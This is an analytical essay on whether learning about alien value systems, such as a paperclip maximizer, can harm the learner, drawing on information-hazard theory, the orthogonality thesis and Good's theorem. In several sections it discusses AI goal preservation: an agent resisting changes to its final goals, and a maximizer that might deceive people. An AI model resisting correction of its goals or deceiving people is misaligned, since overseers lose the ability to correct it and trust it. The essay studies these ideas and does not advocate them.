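# Can Learning About Non-Human Value Systems Be Harmful in Itself?

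## What the question means

A non-human value system is the set of things that an agent very unlike a human wants for their own sake. Writers on AI and on extraterrestrial life have described a number of such agents, nearly all imaginary. The question is whether a true description of such a value system could harm whoever learns it, apart from any weapon or technique it might reveal. Philosophers and AI researchers call this general kind of risk an information hazard.

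Suppose a woman reads an accurate account of a paperclip maximizer, an imagined AI whose only final goal is that there be as many paperclips as possible. She might read *Paperclip maximizer*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI. She learns that the agent scores outcomes by adding up how long each paperclip exists over the lifetime of the universe, so a thousand clips that last an hour count the same as one clip that lasts a thousand hours. It chooses the action that it expects to lead to the most paperclips. It seeks matter and energy because paperclips require them, and it does science because better technology helps it make more. It doesn't change its goal, because it would make fewer paperclips if it wanted something else. It neither likes nor dislikes her, but it could use her atoms to make paperclips. What could go wrong merely because she now knows this?

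Reading about the paperclip maximizer may do no harm, since the agent is imaginary and the reader has not learned how to build one. But it could also affect how she sees her own values. According to the AI Alignment Forum's wiki entry *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, the thought experiment "shows the contingency of human values", meaning that humans might have valued quite different things. A reader who dwells on that may come to hold her own values more loosely.

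Someone who learns about a non-human value system may also come to like it. Venkat Arun, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, does so up to a point in *Let's make paperclips!* He suspects that a world devoted to paperclips would be "surprisingly rich", with interplanetary missions, science on a vast scale and perhaps play, art and something like friendship among the machines. He grants that it would be a catastrophe for humanity. But he likes that world for its exploration, cooperation and culture, which people already liked, so his essay doesn't show someone coming to care about paperclips.

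### Values, and true accounts of them

An agent's value system consists of its final goals and the weight it gives to each. A final goal is something the agent wants for its own sake, not as a means to something else. The paperclip maximizer has only one final goal, which is to make paperclips. It wants steel only as a means to that goal, so steel is not part of its value system.

A list of human values would be longer and much harder to write down. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an early published version of the paperclip example in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), where he also described human motivation as a jumble of competing drives, plans and ideals that may have no top goal. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), he added that people often seem happy to let their final goals drift. The 2003 paperclip agent would fight any attempt to change its goal, so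 an accurate account of human values would presumably help it predict humans but otherwise leave it unchanged. A human who reads about paperclips doesn't protect her own values in this way, so she may be more at risk.

Value systems can be non-human to different degrees. Bostrom points out that an evolved alien might well care about food, injury and offspring, and that one from a social species might resent free-riders much as people do. An artificial mind need not care about any of that. Its only goal could be to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. This possibility rests on the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. A LessWrong entry on alien values describes imaginary creatures that spend all their time building heaps with a prime number of rocks in each.

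The paperclip story has two readings, which differ in how alien the AI's values are. LessWrong's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")* traces the idea to a post by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Extropians mailing list. Many people take the story to be about an AI whose makers asked for paperclips and got far too many, so its goal is an exaggerated human wish. Yudkowsky has since explained that he meant an AI whose makers gave it some other goal, but whose internal processes settled on something that looks arbitrary to humans. Nobody ever wanted what this AI wants, so readers will find it harder to see anything familiar in its values.

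The term "information hazard" comes from Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011), which defines it as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". Bostrom excludes false information, mostly because the ways it hurts people are obvious. He also excludes speech that causes harm by being an order, such as a dictator's command to invade. If our reader believes a false story that paperclips can feel pleasure, and fills her house with them, that is an ordinary error, not an information hazard.

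A description of a value system can be accurate even if the values are wrong. In one of Bostrom's examples, Bob believes that a certain scripture is literally true and follows all its instructions. The scripture contains the presumably false instruction to drink sea water, which Bob has not yet come across. If someone shows him the passage, he is harmed by learning something true, that the scripture contains this instruction. Similarly, it is true that a paperclip maximizer ranks outcomes by paperclips, whether or not paperclips are worth anything.

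Bostrom acknowledges that he only lists ways information could do harm, without trying to work out how common or serious the harms are or how they compare with the benefits of knowledge. He thinks that the best response to a hazard is often to carry on as if it did not exist, and that ignorance is often more dangerous than knowledge. *What are information hazards?* (2020), a post written for Convergence Analysis, a group that studies existential risk, recommends the label "potential information hazard" where nobody has a specific reason to suspect harm. On the facts so far, the paperclip account is at most a potential information hazard.

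### Harm from knowing and harm from use

Bostrom's definition covers two different kinds of harm. *Direct harm* comes from learning something, while the other kind comes from someone using the knowledge. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021), a survey of the dangers of AI systems that produce text, includes examples of both. A health diagnosis can distress the patient who hears it, even if nobody acts on it. Advice on covering up a crime does harm when someone follows it.

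Learning a paperclip maximizer's values differs from receiving a diagnosis because the values are not about the person learning them. A closer parallel is an idea that causes people great mental harm, which GreaterWrong's forum wiki entry *Information Hazards* mentions alongside a recipe for garage cold fusion. The entry does not name such an idea.

The question covers only direct harm. An engineer who read the account and built an AI with that goal could cause terrible harm, but that harm would come from using the account as a specification, as someone might use a bomb design or a pathogen genome. Some arguments for restricting information apply only to cases like that. *Some information is too dangerous to be on the internet* (2025) proposes that spreading certain information is wrong because using it is always wrong. Even if that principle is right, it gives no reason to keep the account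 from our reader, who has no use for it.

The line between direct and indirect harm blurs when the learner becomes dangerous. Suppose the account somehow made her care about paperclips and she began to steal metal. Other people would suffer, but the harm would still count as direct because the knowledge would have changed what she wants, whereas a lockpicking manual would only have changed what she can do. The category is therefore a little wider than the one in the Convergence Analysis post, which covers only harm to the knower as a direct result of knowing. The post reports finding no established term even for that narrower group, and suggests "knowledge hazards" or "direct information hazards".

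Seven of Bostrom's types bear on direct harm from value systems:

- A role model hazard is the risk that a bad example corrupts us, even when we know that it is bad. His case is the "Werther effect": the copycat suicides that followed Goethe's novel of 1774, and similar ones after press reports of well-known cases.
- An ideological hazard arises when information meets false or incomplete beliefs and sends somebody in a bad direction, as with Bob and the sea water.
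- A mindset hazard is the risk that someone's basic attitude to life changes for the worse. Nietzsche thought that an excess of history could sap people's zest for living.
- A norm hazard threatens the shared expectations that hold a rule in place. People who find out that everyone around them takes bribes have less reason to stay honest.
- A commitment hazard is the risk that knowing something makes it harder to commit credibly to a course of action. When two drivers race at each other and the first to swerve loses, a driver in a blindfold has the advantage; blackmail, likewise, needs a target who knows about the threat.
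- A belief-constituted value hazard exists if some part of a good life consists in a state of belief or attention, so that new information can remove it without causing any distress. Innocence may be an example.
- An information system hazard is the risk that some input makes a non-human information system behave badly, as a computer virus does.

These examples all come from human life or ordinary computing. Applying the types to alien values is an inference, and it looks shaky for some of them. A role model is normally somebody a person could imagine copying, and it is not clear that a paperclip maximizer qualifies. Bostrom excludes most AI dangers from the last type because they would come from the system's own cleverness and goals. But if an AI behaved badly because of something in the text it had learned from, the cause would be an input, and the last type would seem to apply.

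Bostrom also qualifies the role model hazard in a footnote. He writes that meeting many kinds of role model can give a person more to choose from, and that knowing something of the dark side can make her wiser. Too much fear of contamination, he adds, is stultifying and can turn into bigotry.

### How well one knows the values, and who knows them

"Knowing about" a value system can mean at least four things. Our reader might know only that minds with such values could exist. She might be able to describe the values (one goal, measured by how many paperclips exist and for how long). She might be able to predict choices made from them, for example that the maximizer would melt down a cathedral for its iron unless the work used up more paperclips than the iron would yield. Or she might be moved by them, so that she feels some pull towards there being more paperclips and acts on it.

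These degrees don't always come in order, because prediction is sometimes possible before description. Bostrom argues that one can often predict something about an agent without knowing its final goals, since certain intermediate aims, such as staying in existence, help with almost any goal. The degrees matter because different hazards require different ones. Doubt about one's own values could start from merely knowing that other values are possible. A threat from an alien mind seems to require some ability to predict what that mind would do. A role model hazard requires the reader to be moved by what they learn.

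Most of the disagreement is about whether predicting what another mind wants can change what you want. A chess player works out what her opponent wants to do next without starting to want it herself, and perhaps all understanding is like that. *The Orthogonality Thesis & Ontological Crises* (2016), an essay on a personal blog, claims that people understand one another by simulating the other's perspective, and that they keep parts of that perspective afterward. The essay considers this partly a strength because it makes a mind more resilient when its picture of the world changes, though it also makes the mind's values less unified. This account of human psychology needs experimental support. Even if it is true between people, it might not extend to a mind that a person could simulate very little of from the inside.

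The learner could also be a whole society or an AI system. A society can be harmed even if merely knowing the fact harms none of its members, because norms depend on what people expect of each other. The closest thing to a study of this is *Would contact with extraterrestrials benefit or harm humanity?* (2011), a scenario analysis with a section on information hazards. Most of its scenarios involve harm by use, such as humans following a message's instructions and building a dangerous device, or turning facts about alien biology into a disease. It also notes that contact between modern and stone age societies has usually ended in the demise of the stone age society. That seems closer to direct harm, but such contact brought disease and conquest along with new ideas, and their effects are hard to separate in the historical record.

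The four degrees may be harder to keep apart in an AI system. A person can read about the paperclip maximizer and remember it without being changed by it. Training a language model on text adjusts the same internal numbers that produce its behaviour, so there is no obvious separation between what it can describe and what it tends to do. Researchers can test whether one affects the other in practice.

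No literature addresses this question directly, so an answer has to draw on work about related problems. The closest is probably *Balancing exploration and resistance to memetic threats after AGI*, a January 2024 memo by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety organisation. It considers a future civilisation that has a well-behaved superintelligence and wants to reflect on its values before it spreads to the stars. Its people should consider many value systems, so as not to miss a good one, but some value systems might be "traps". A value system is a trap for a given person if merely considering it gives her a more than 50% chance of permanently adopting it, and if it is at most 1% as good as the value system she would reach through a perfect process of reflection. The difficulty is telling the traps from the good value systems without considering either.

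If traps exist, they are the clearest case of direct harm, because understanding such a value system is almost enough to be moved by it. The memo gives little evidence for them. It says that a value system that tells its holders never to consider another one is easy to imagine, but acknowledges that this doesn't work well at present because people don't obey their values perfectly. It also cites the spread of Christianity and Islam, while noting that missionaries often had the advantage of power and technology, and predicts that a superintelligence could search for far more contagious ideas than any so far. But Christianity and Islam are human value systems, which developed among people and appeal to things people already care about. A paperclip maximizer's values lack that appeal and seem very unlikely to spread to people.

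## Whether intelligence and goals are independent

A clever paperclip maximizer would learn a lot about human values, since it might have to bargain with people or deceive them, but nothing it learned would make it care about anything except paperclips. If it can know human values thoroughly without sharing them, then perhaps a human can know the maximizer's values without sharing them. This is the simplest reason to think that learning about an alien value system is safe, and it rests on the orthogonality thesis.

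### What the thesis claims

Bostrom explains the thesis with a graph that has intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other. Almost every point on the graph stands for an agent that could exist in principle. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends, and someone can have plenty of that skill and still want something absurd. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man cares about his future pleasures and pains in the usual way, except for any that fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony on a future Tuesday over the mildest pain on a Wednesday. Parfit thinks this is irrational, but the man could still be highly intelligent in Bostrom's sense.

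The thesis that intelligence and goals are independent has exceptions. A very stupid agent may not have enough memory for complicated goals, and an agent that strongly wants to be stupid won't stay intelligent for long. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Stuart Armstrong says the thesis is false if taken literally. He excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, and goals so complicated that they would cripple the agent, such as one that takes five planets' worth of material to describe. He defends the claim that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any other goal.

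In *Orthogonality Thesis*, Yudkowsky separates a weak form of the thesis from a strong form. Suppose that aliens offered us a fortune for every paperclip we made. We could work out what to do without special difficulty, by estimating how many paperclips each plan would yield and looking for a plan that yields many. The weak form is that, since this problem can be solved, there could be an agent that solves it simply because it wants paperclips. The strong form adds that such an agent is no harder to design than the problem itself requires. The agent doesn't have to be twisted or inefficient, and it could do at least as well as we would for pay. The strong form would be false if, say, the agent could only keep pursuing paperclips by being too dim to notice that they are pointless.

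Even the strong form doesn't mean that engineers could easily give a machine the goal they want. Bostrom says in a footnote that this might be difficult even for people who already knew how to make the machine intelligent.

### The arguments for it

Bostrom's main argument is short. An agent can search intelligently for good plans whatever the plans are for, so the ability to search doesn't tie it to any one goal. Someone might object that a sufficiently intelligent agent would acquire certain beliefs, for example that suffering is bad, and that these beliefs would give it new motives. David Hume's theory of motivation blocks this objection, because Hume held that beliefs alone can't move anyone to act without some desire. But philosophers still argue about Hume's theory, and Bostrom thinks that the thesis could be true without it in any of three ways:

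- The agent might have standing desires strong enough to override whatever its beliefs inclined it to do.
- High intelligence might not bring the motivating beliefs with it.
- The agent might be so alien that nothing in it works like a human belief or desire, although it still steers towards its goal.

Armstrong avoids relying on Hume by arguing from the kinds of machine that could exist. He begins with AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that would maximise any reward signal, but that no real computer could run. He then imagines giving an agent like AIXI the job of designing a machine that could exist in our universe and would pursue some goal. If the agent succeeds, the machine is possible, even though the agent itself is not. To deny the thesis, one has to name a goal for which both this agent and a determined human society with a million years and huge resources must fail. The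 argument is weaker than it looks, because whether the agent would succeed is part of the dispute.

He has a better argument about oracles, which are superintelligent AIs that only answer questions about the world, and answer them accurately. Anyone who had an oracle could connect it to a much simpler AI whose goal is to make paperclips. The simpler AI would ask the oracle what each possible action leads to, then choose the action that leads to the most paperclips. Together the two would be a superintelligent paperclip maximizer, so anyone who denies the thesis also has to deny that oracles are possible. It is hard to believe that oracles are impossible, because people use forecasts for conflicting purposes all the time.

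### From the thesis to safe learning

If the thesis is true, our reader might reason that she can study the paperclip maximizer safely:

1. What another agent wants is a matter of fact, so finding it out gives her a factual belief.
2. Factual beliefs do not fix anyone's final goals.
3. So her final goals will stay as they were.

Yudkowsky's account of the maximizer supports the first step. On his view, the maximizer can be thought of as answering only factual questions, such as how many paperclips an action will lead to. When it takes a person apart for her atoms, it never considers what anything is worth, so it isn't disagreeing with her about the worth of a human life. Our reader can therefore learn exactly how it ranks outcomes without encountering any claim about how anyone ought to rank them. That is enough to describe the maximizer's values and predict its choices, but it might not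 be enough for a fuller kind of understanding if some values only make sense to a person who feels drawn to them.

Such facts can still change what she does. Suppose she already wants other agents to get what they want, at least when it's easy for her to help. If she learned that a real paperclip maximizer existed, she might send it a box of paperclips. But she would only have found a new way to serve a goal she already had. Bostrom expects intelligent agents to routinely revise their subordinate goals in this way.

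Factual beliefs do not fix final goals in the sense that no collection of facts about paperclips logically requires our reader to want any. But a belief could cause her goals to change without giving her any reason to change them, just as a blow to the head could. Armstrong describes something similar when he imagines an AI in which one part threatens another into pursuing a goal. He remarks that if the threatened part were anything like a human, it would quickly take on that goal as its own, and he cites hostages with Stockholm syndrome. Hostages are frightened and dependent, whereas our reader is only reading, so this is poor evidence about her. But it suggests that someone can accept the thesis and still think that human goals are easy to disturb, since the two premises imply only that the reader's goals could stay as they were.

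Goal preservation, an agent's tendency to resist changes to its own final goals, might close this gap. The paperclip maximizer resists such changes because it would make fewer paperclips if it wanted something else, and Bostrom argues that most agents have a similar reason. In Yudkowsky's example, Gandhi refuses a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he expects that more people would die if he took it. Similarly, if our reader noticed herself starting to care about paperclips for their own sake, she would have a reason to put the book down.

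But Gandhi knows what the pill does. Our reader may not know what a text will do to her, and if it gradually makes her fonder of paperclips, she'll also become less inclined to object. Bostrom lists several reasons why an agent might even change its final goals deliberately:

- It might want to reassure trading partners who can see what its goals are.
- Other agents might care about its goals, and it might want to please or frustrate them.
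- It might want to become a different kind of agent, for example one that is moved by compassion.
- It might drop a goal that costs more to store than it is ever likely to matter.

Humans sometimes do this too. Someone who doesn't much like children may decide to have a child, expecting to value the child for its own sake once it arrives.

Wanting to preserve one's goals can also be a reason to avoid knowledge. If our reader had good evidence that an account would change her goals, she would have the same reason not to read it that Gandhi has to refuse the pill. An agent doesn't need to worry about what it reads if its goals are stable, and the theorem that free information cannot harm an ideal agent also assumes that the agent's goals are fixed.

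### Whether moral truths must motivate

Moral truths may differ from facts about what an agent happens to want. Moral realists think some things are good or bad whatever anyone believes. If they are right, our reader might learn both that an alien wants something and that the thing is worth wanting. This is unlikely if the alien wants paperclips, but suppose an alien species cares about a kind of suffering that humans have never noticed, and is right to care. Could our reader recognise this and remain completely unmoved?

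Externalists about moral motivation say that she could, because being moved also takes a desire, such as the desire to do what is right. Internalists say that moral judgement and motivation are necessarily connected, though they disagree about how. Yudkowsky thinks that most modern internalists hold the fairly modest view that someone who calls an action right is partly claiming that it motivates them. He contrasts this with "universalist moral internalism", the view that what is right must motivate anyone who understands it.

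Only the universalist view contradicts the orthogonality thesis. A paperclip maximizer could predict exactly what humans will say and think about morality and still go on making paperclips. A universalist might reply that it doesn't truly understand morality, or that it isn't really intelligent. Yudkowsky responds that if a machine can build a shell of solar collectors around a star, refusing to call it intelligent doesn't change what it can do. The universalist could instead claim that the maximizer's indifference to morality must make it worse at practical tasks. That would be a real objection to the thesis, but the universalist would need to argue for it.

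Bostrom thinks the thesis could be true even if moral facts motivate everyone who fully grasps them, because an agent might be superb at planning yet lack the faculty needed to grasp them. This seems plausible for a machine. But the possibility doesn't protect our reader, who presumably has that faculty if anyone does.

If the universalists are right, learning a moral truth from the aliens would change what she wants. *Against Coercion* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about machines, arguing that if moral realism is true, an AI that is a genuine moral agent will adopt the objective values whether or not its designers want it to. Our reader could be worse off even though her values would be closer to the right ones. For example, she might give away her savings to help creatures that her family thinks don't matter. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2023) accepts an extreme version of this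 in *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True*. He writes that if it would be objectively good for an AI to kill us, then we should die, although that would be unfortunate for us. Someone can agree with him that the AI's values had improved and still count the humans as harmed.

None of this makes an accurate account of false values dangerous. A reader who learns that the maximizer wants paperclips doesn't learn that paperclips are worth wanting, so even a universalist has no reason to expect the account to change the reader's goals.

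### Possible minds and actual ones

The main problem with the argument for safe learning is that the orthogonality thesis is only about which agents are possible. Yudkowsky says that it requires at least one possible agent with a given goal, and that it isn't meant to hold for every way of building agents. For example, AIXI-tl, a computable version of AIXI, can only care about its own sensory data, such as a reward signal, so it would be hard to make it care about creating huge diamonds in the outside world. Armstrong claims only that certain combinations of intelligence and goals can exist, and says he won't try to show that the two vary freely "in any dynamical sense".

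The orthogonality thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and final goals are possible, so it leaves open how an agent's goals change as it learns. It seems possible for one highly intelligent agent to keep its final goal whatever it reads, and for another to adopt the final goal of whichever agent it read about last. Humans are presumably somewhere in between, but the thesis doesn't determine where. Armstrong himself notes that neither humans nor neural networks are designed around a utility function, a formula for scoring outcomes that a programmer could replace without changing the rest of the system.

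The three arguments Bostrom makes without relying on Hume don't help our reader either, because each describes a mind that could keep its goals, and she isn't much like any of them. The first mind has desires strong enough to override everything else, but few human desires are that strong and steady. The second is intelligent without acquiring a belief that motivates it. Perhaps intelligence alone wouldn't give our reader such a belief, but a book could. The third has no beliefs or desires, and she certainly has both.

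Defenders of the thesis sometimes seem to claim more than that high intelligence can be combined with almost any goal. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) carefully states the thesis as the claim that there is roughly "no intrinsic relationship between intelligence and final goals", so that making a system very intelligent doesn't guarantee that it will have any particular goal. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects to one of Armstrong's formulations. He probably meant that very few combinations of high intelligence and motivation are impossible, but his words more naturally suggest that high intelligence is about equally likely to go with any motivation. The essay also criticizes him for arguing against a needlessly strong opposing view, that all superintelligences designed by humans would end up with one of a small set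 of goals.

In an earlier draft, *General purpose intelligence*, Armstrong had a more modest aim. He wanted people who assume that a clever enough AI would work out the right morality to give positive arguments for this. One commenter on the draft suggested they defend the weaker claim that agents with strange goals can exist but are unstable, and that if their values can drift at all, they will soon drift to the right ones. If that were true, a paperclip maximizer could exist but might soon lose its goal.

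### Objections to the thesis itself

If the thesis is false, learning about alien values might be either more dangerous or less, depending on what connects intelligence to goals.

Bentham's Bulldog argues that intelligence and goals are connected in a way that would make learning safer. He puts the probability of moral realism at about 85%. If it is true, he thinks, a sufficiently intelligent and rational agent would discover that pleasure is worth pursuing and paperclips aren't, and would act accordingly. An agent able to take over the world would have to understand mathematics and know which things are impossible, and he sees no reason why it couldn't also understand morality. He adds that humans have overcome some of their evolved instincts through reflection. He doesn't claim to have refuted the thesis that intelligence and goals are independent, and gives it a probability of nearly 50%.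 He also quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who says that someone who accepts a practical version of the thesis can't see education as a way to make people morally better.

One commenter distinguished procedural rationality, which includes weighing evidence and avoiding incoherence, from substantive rationality, which is responding correctly to the reasons there are. Reasoning makes an agent's beliefs more coherent, but there may be many coherent sets of beliefs, and an agent that starts with the wrong beliefs may never reach the true set. Another commenter pointed out that Parfit's man isn't ignorant of anything. He knows that Tuesday is an arbitrary label and that the pain will hurt, so it isn't clear what he would discover by becoming more intelligent. Assuming that intelligent agents must also be rational in Parfit's sense would be assuming the conclusion. Bentham's Bulldog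 answered that reasoning can reveal new truths as well as make existing beliefs more coherent. His critics seem right that he hasn't shown that every intelligent agent must reason in this way. But humans sometimes appear to improve their values by learning, and Aaronson's remark is more plausible about them than about machines.

Other critics expect intelligence to influence goals without making them good. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* accepts that a paperclip maximizer is possible, but argues that among agents that compete and improve themselves, those whose goals favour intelligence and keeping options open have a "systematic Darwinian advantage". This argument concerns which agents win in the long run, and a population can change in that way even if no member changes its goals. In *The Obliqueness Thesis*, Jessica Taylor argues that intelligence and values are neither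 independent nor the same thing. If she is right, learning could affect an agent's values, but it would take further evidence to say how much or in which direction.

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), Francis Heylighen of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel makes the objection that bears most directly on human readers. He argues that knowledge and values evolved together in living things because both helped them survive. When a berry tastes bitter, an animal spits it out. The taste is both a bad experience and a prediction that the berry may be poisonous. Similarly, eyes pick out dangers and opportunities and mostly ignore the rest of a scene.

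Heylighen thinks that any real intelligence needs values to determine what is relevant. A chess player has about 30 possible moves at each turn, and a game has about 60 turns, which gives 30<sup>60</sup>, or roughly 4 × 10<sup>88</sup>, possible sequences, far too many to examine. An agent in the real world has far more possibilities to consider, so if it compared them all by how many paperclips they led to, it would never finish comparing them and would make no paperclips. AI researchers call this the frame problem. Heylighen says that organisms avoid it because their many values direct their attention to what matters, and that language models avoid it because they absorb human values along with human knowledge from their training text. He concludes that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to either.

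This is a good objection to an agent that searches exhaustively, but a paperclip maximizer needn't do that. If aliens paid us for paperclips, we would use rules of thumb to decide which plans were worth considering, and Yudkowsky would say that a maximizer could too. Heylighen might answer that our rules of thumb carry human values. That may be true of ours, but he doesn't show that it must be true of every possible set. So his argument doesn't refute the weak form of the thesis, and is better as an account of how humans and language models actually work.

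As an account of humans, it undermines the claim that our reader can store facts about the maximizer separately from her goals. It also suggests that her values would be hard to dislodge. According to Heylighen, human values are spread across many mechanisms in the body and brain, and when one pushes towards an extreme, the others tend to hold it back. A passing enthusiasm for paperclips would have to compete with hunger, fear, affection and everything else that motivates her.

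A language model has no hunger or fear to guide it, so if it gets its values from text, as Heylighen says, the content of that text presumably matters. Heylighen expects the result to be benign, because most published writing condemns murder and theft. As evidence, he describes how a model would probably complete the sentence "Killing innocent people is ...", but he reports no experiment of his own on whether unusual text can shift a model's values. He is also sure that a model asked to maximise paperclip production would never propose using human flesh as raw material. He writes that nothing in its training would suggest this, except perhaps the commentaries on Bostrom's thought experiment.

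## Why free information cannot harm an ideal agent

If our reader's goals would stay the same whatever she learned about the paperclip maximizer, then, given a few further assumptions, she should expect reading the account to do her no harm. This follows from a proof in the statistician I. J. Good's *On the Principle of Total Evidence* (1967). The proof applies to agents who maximise expected utility, the average value of an act's possible outcomes, weighted by how likely the agent thinks they are. Good showed that such an agent never does worse, in expectation, by deciding after seeing free evidence than by deciding before. The philosopher Brian Skyrms reports in *The Value of Knowledge* that Frank Ramsey sketched a version of this result in the 1920s.

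### The newcomer

Suppose a newcomer is about to settle next to our reader. It is either a trader or a paperclip maximizer, and the reader thinks these are equally likely. She can build a wall or trade. The numbers are invented and stand for how much she values each outcome.

| | Newcomer is a trader | Newcomer is a paperclip maximizer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build a wall | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Trade | 10 | −10 | 0 |

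If she has to decide without knowing the newcomer's values, she builds the wall and gets 5. If she can learn them first, she trades with a trader and walls off a maximizer. Her expected payoff is then (10 + 5) / 2 = 7.5, so the knowledge is worth 2.5 to her.

Good's general result is an inequality:

Σ<sub>e</sub> P(e) · max<sub>a</sub> EU(a | e) ≥ max<sub>a</sub> Σ<sub>e</sub> P(e) · EU(a | e)

Here *e* is a possible answer to her question, P(e) is how likely she thinks that answer is before she asks, *a* is an act, and EU(a | e) is the act's expected utility given the answer. On the left she picks the best act for each answer and then averages, while on the right she has to pick one act for all the answers.

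Whatever answer an ideal agent gets, she can still choose the act she would have chosen without it, and then she does exactly as well as she would have done. If she instead picks the best act for each answer, she does at least as well whatever the answer is, and so at least as well on average. She expects to do strictly better if there is any chance that the answer will lead her to a better act. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare this to a government that wants to maximise its citizens' total income. Giving each American state the tax regime that is best there can't lower that total, because the government could have given them all the same one.

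Information can still lead to a bad outcome. Suppose our reader has only a scout's report, and the scout is right 80% of the time. If he reports a trader, trading is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6, so she trades. Otherwise she builds the wall. She expects 5.5 on average, which is more than the 5 she would get by always building the wall. But one time in ten the scout mistakes a maximizer for a trader, and she loses 10. If he were right only 70% of the time, she would build the wall whatever he reported, so his report would be worth nothing to her.

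The agent's expectation also depends on her own beliefs, so it is only as accurate as they are. Bostrom's Bob, who trusts his scripture, would expect to gain from reading the passage about sea water. He could satisfy all of Good's assumptions and still end up ill. So an ideological hazard can harm even an agent who reasons perfectly, if she starts from false beliefs.

### What Good assumes

Good assumes, among other things, that the agent's utilities stay fixed, that she updates her beliefs correctly, that nobody else reacts to what she knows, and that she places no value on the beliefs themselves. Dropping any one of these four assumptions makes a different kind of harm possible.

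Skyrms points out that the agent must not only update correctly but also be certain in advance that she will, and that she will then choose the best act. He imagines a prisoner who expects his captor to put a worm in his brain that will make him believe the opposite of whatever an experiment shows. He also imagines a compulsive loser, who draws the right conclusion and then picks the worst option. In either condition, our reader would wall off the trader and trade with the maximizer, for an average of −2.5. She should prefer to stay ignorant if she thinks there is more than a 25% chance that she will get things backwards. Someone inclined to read human motives into a maximizer might make this kind of mistake.

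Skyrms shows that the theorem also holds for learning that doesn't make the agent certain of any fact, including just thinking harder, as long as she trusts the process. If she trusts it, then on the supposition that she will end up 90% sure that the newcomer is a trader, she should now think it 90% likely. Our reader could trust a careful field report in this way, but she shouldn't trust a pamphlet that the maximizer wrote to win her over.

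Looking must also not change what she looks at. Skyrms's example is an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to make sure. With values, the greater worry is that other agents will react. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, credit Jack Hirshleifer with showing in 1971 that when someone acquires information, other people's responses can reduce welfare. Suppose a maximizer would strike first if it noticed our reader studying it, so that the wall would then be worth −5. Learning now yields (10 − 5) / 2 = 2.5, and she does better not to look. For the same reason, the proof doesn't cover a threat that works only on people who understand the threatener.

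Finally, she must not care about her own state of belief. The blog post *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* describes someone choosing between a crime novel and a biography. She prefers the novel for its suspense, but would prefer the biography if she knew who the villain was. So she has good reason to avoid even a free, accurate plot summary. Similarly, our reader might sleep badly if she knew that she lived next to a maximizer. If sleeping badly would be worse for her than a loss of 5, she should expect to do better by building the wall and never finding out.

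A commenter on the post replied that reading a novel when you already know the ending is a different act from reading it without knowing. Wheeler's *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too* sets out a similar, standard defence of the theorem, which is that learning has a hidden drawback in every apparent exception, so the information was never free. Ahmed and Salow likewise call information "free" only if getting it involves nothing that the agent considers a drawback.

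The defence protects the theorem but makes it much less reassuring. If information counts as free only when learning it does no direct harm, the theorem applies only where there is no such harm, so it can't be used to show that there is none. The theorem does show that knowledge improves decisions, a benefit our reader can weigh against any direct harm.

### If learning might change her goals

Good scores every outcome by the same utilities, before and after the agent learns. Suppose there is a probability *p* that learning the newcomer's values makes our reader switch to the other goal, so that she comes to care about paperclips and nothing else. By her present values, that outcome is worth −20. Learning then yields

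7.5 × (1 − p) − 20p = 7.5 − 27.5p

She can get 5 by building the wall blind, so learning is a mistake if *p* is above 2.5 / 27.5, or about 9%.

That figure depends heavily on the numbers chosen. If the switch were worth −200, a risk of 1.2% would be too much, and if it were worth 0, she could accept a risk of up to a third. The benefit also matters, and people who will never meet a paperclip maximizer have few decisions that learning what it wants could improve. If the knowledge were worth 0.1 to our reader instead of 2.5, a 0.4% chance of switching would outweigh it. The true chance may be far smaller than that, but the theorem doesn't help to estimate it.

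It also matters which values she judges the outcome by. After the switch she would be glad she had read the account, since there would be more paperclips. But she has to decide before reading it, and like Gandhi with his pill, she should presumably go by the values she has then. The case is harder if she suspects her present values are mistaken, because she might then count some changes as improvements and see the chance of one as a reason to read on.

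London and Mohseni prove a result like Good's for agents who are unsure of their own values. In their example, an arborist and a baker find a rare orange and see only two options, splitting it or fighting over it. When they stop to think, the arborist realises that she wants the seeds and the baker that he wants the rind, so each can have everything they care about. The proof is similar to Good's. Dividing a vague option into more exact versions lets the agent choose the best one instead of accepting an average of them all.

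They also find, in a simple model of bargaining, that the more two sides' priorities differ, the more each expects to gain from this kind of reflection. A human and a paperclip maximizer, for example, want such different things that each might give up something it hardly values for something it values a lot. But they assume that both sides keep the deal, and our reader presumably fears trading with the maximizer because it might not.

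London and Mohseni's theorem assumes that an agent values each option now as much as she expects to value it after reflection. A reader who expects a book to make her fonder of paperclips violates this condition, so the theorem doesn't apply to her. London and Mohseni say they are modelling only cases where an agent works out more precisely what she is already committed to, not experiences that transform what she wants.

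### Other exceptions to the theorem

Philosophers have published further exceptions, most of which have little to do with values in particular. Ahmed and Salow imagine an unmarked clock whose single hand can point in any of 60 directions. A quick glance shows the hand's position only to within one place. For 60 cents our reader can buy a bet that pays a dollar if the position is odd, or one that pays a dollar if it is even. Before looking, she should refuse both. If the hand is at 53, a glance leaves her with 52, 53 and 54 as possibilities. Two of these are even, so she bets on even and loses. She would lose in the same way wherever the hand was, so she can foresee that looking will cost her money.

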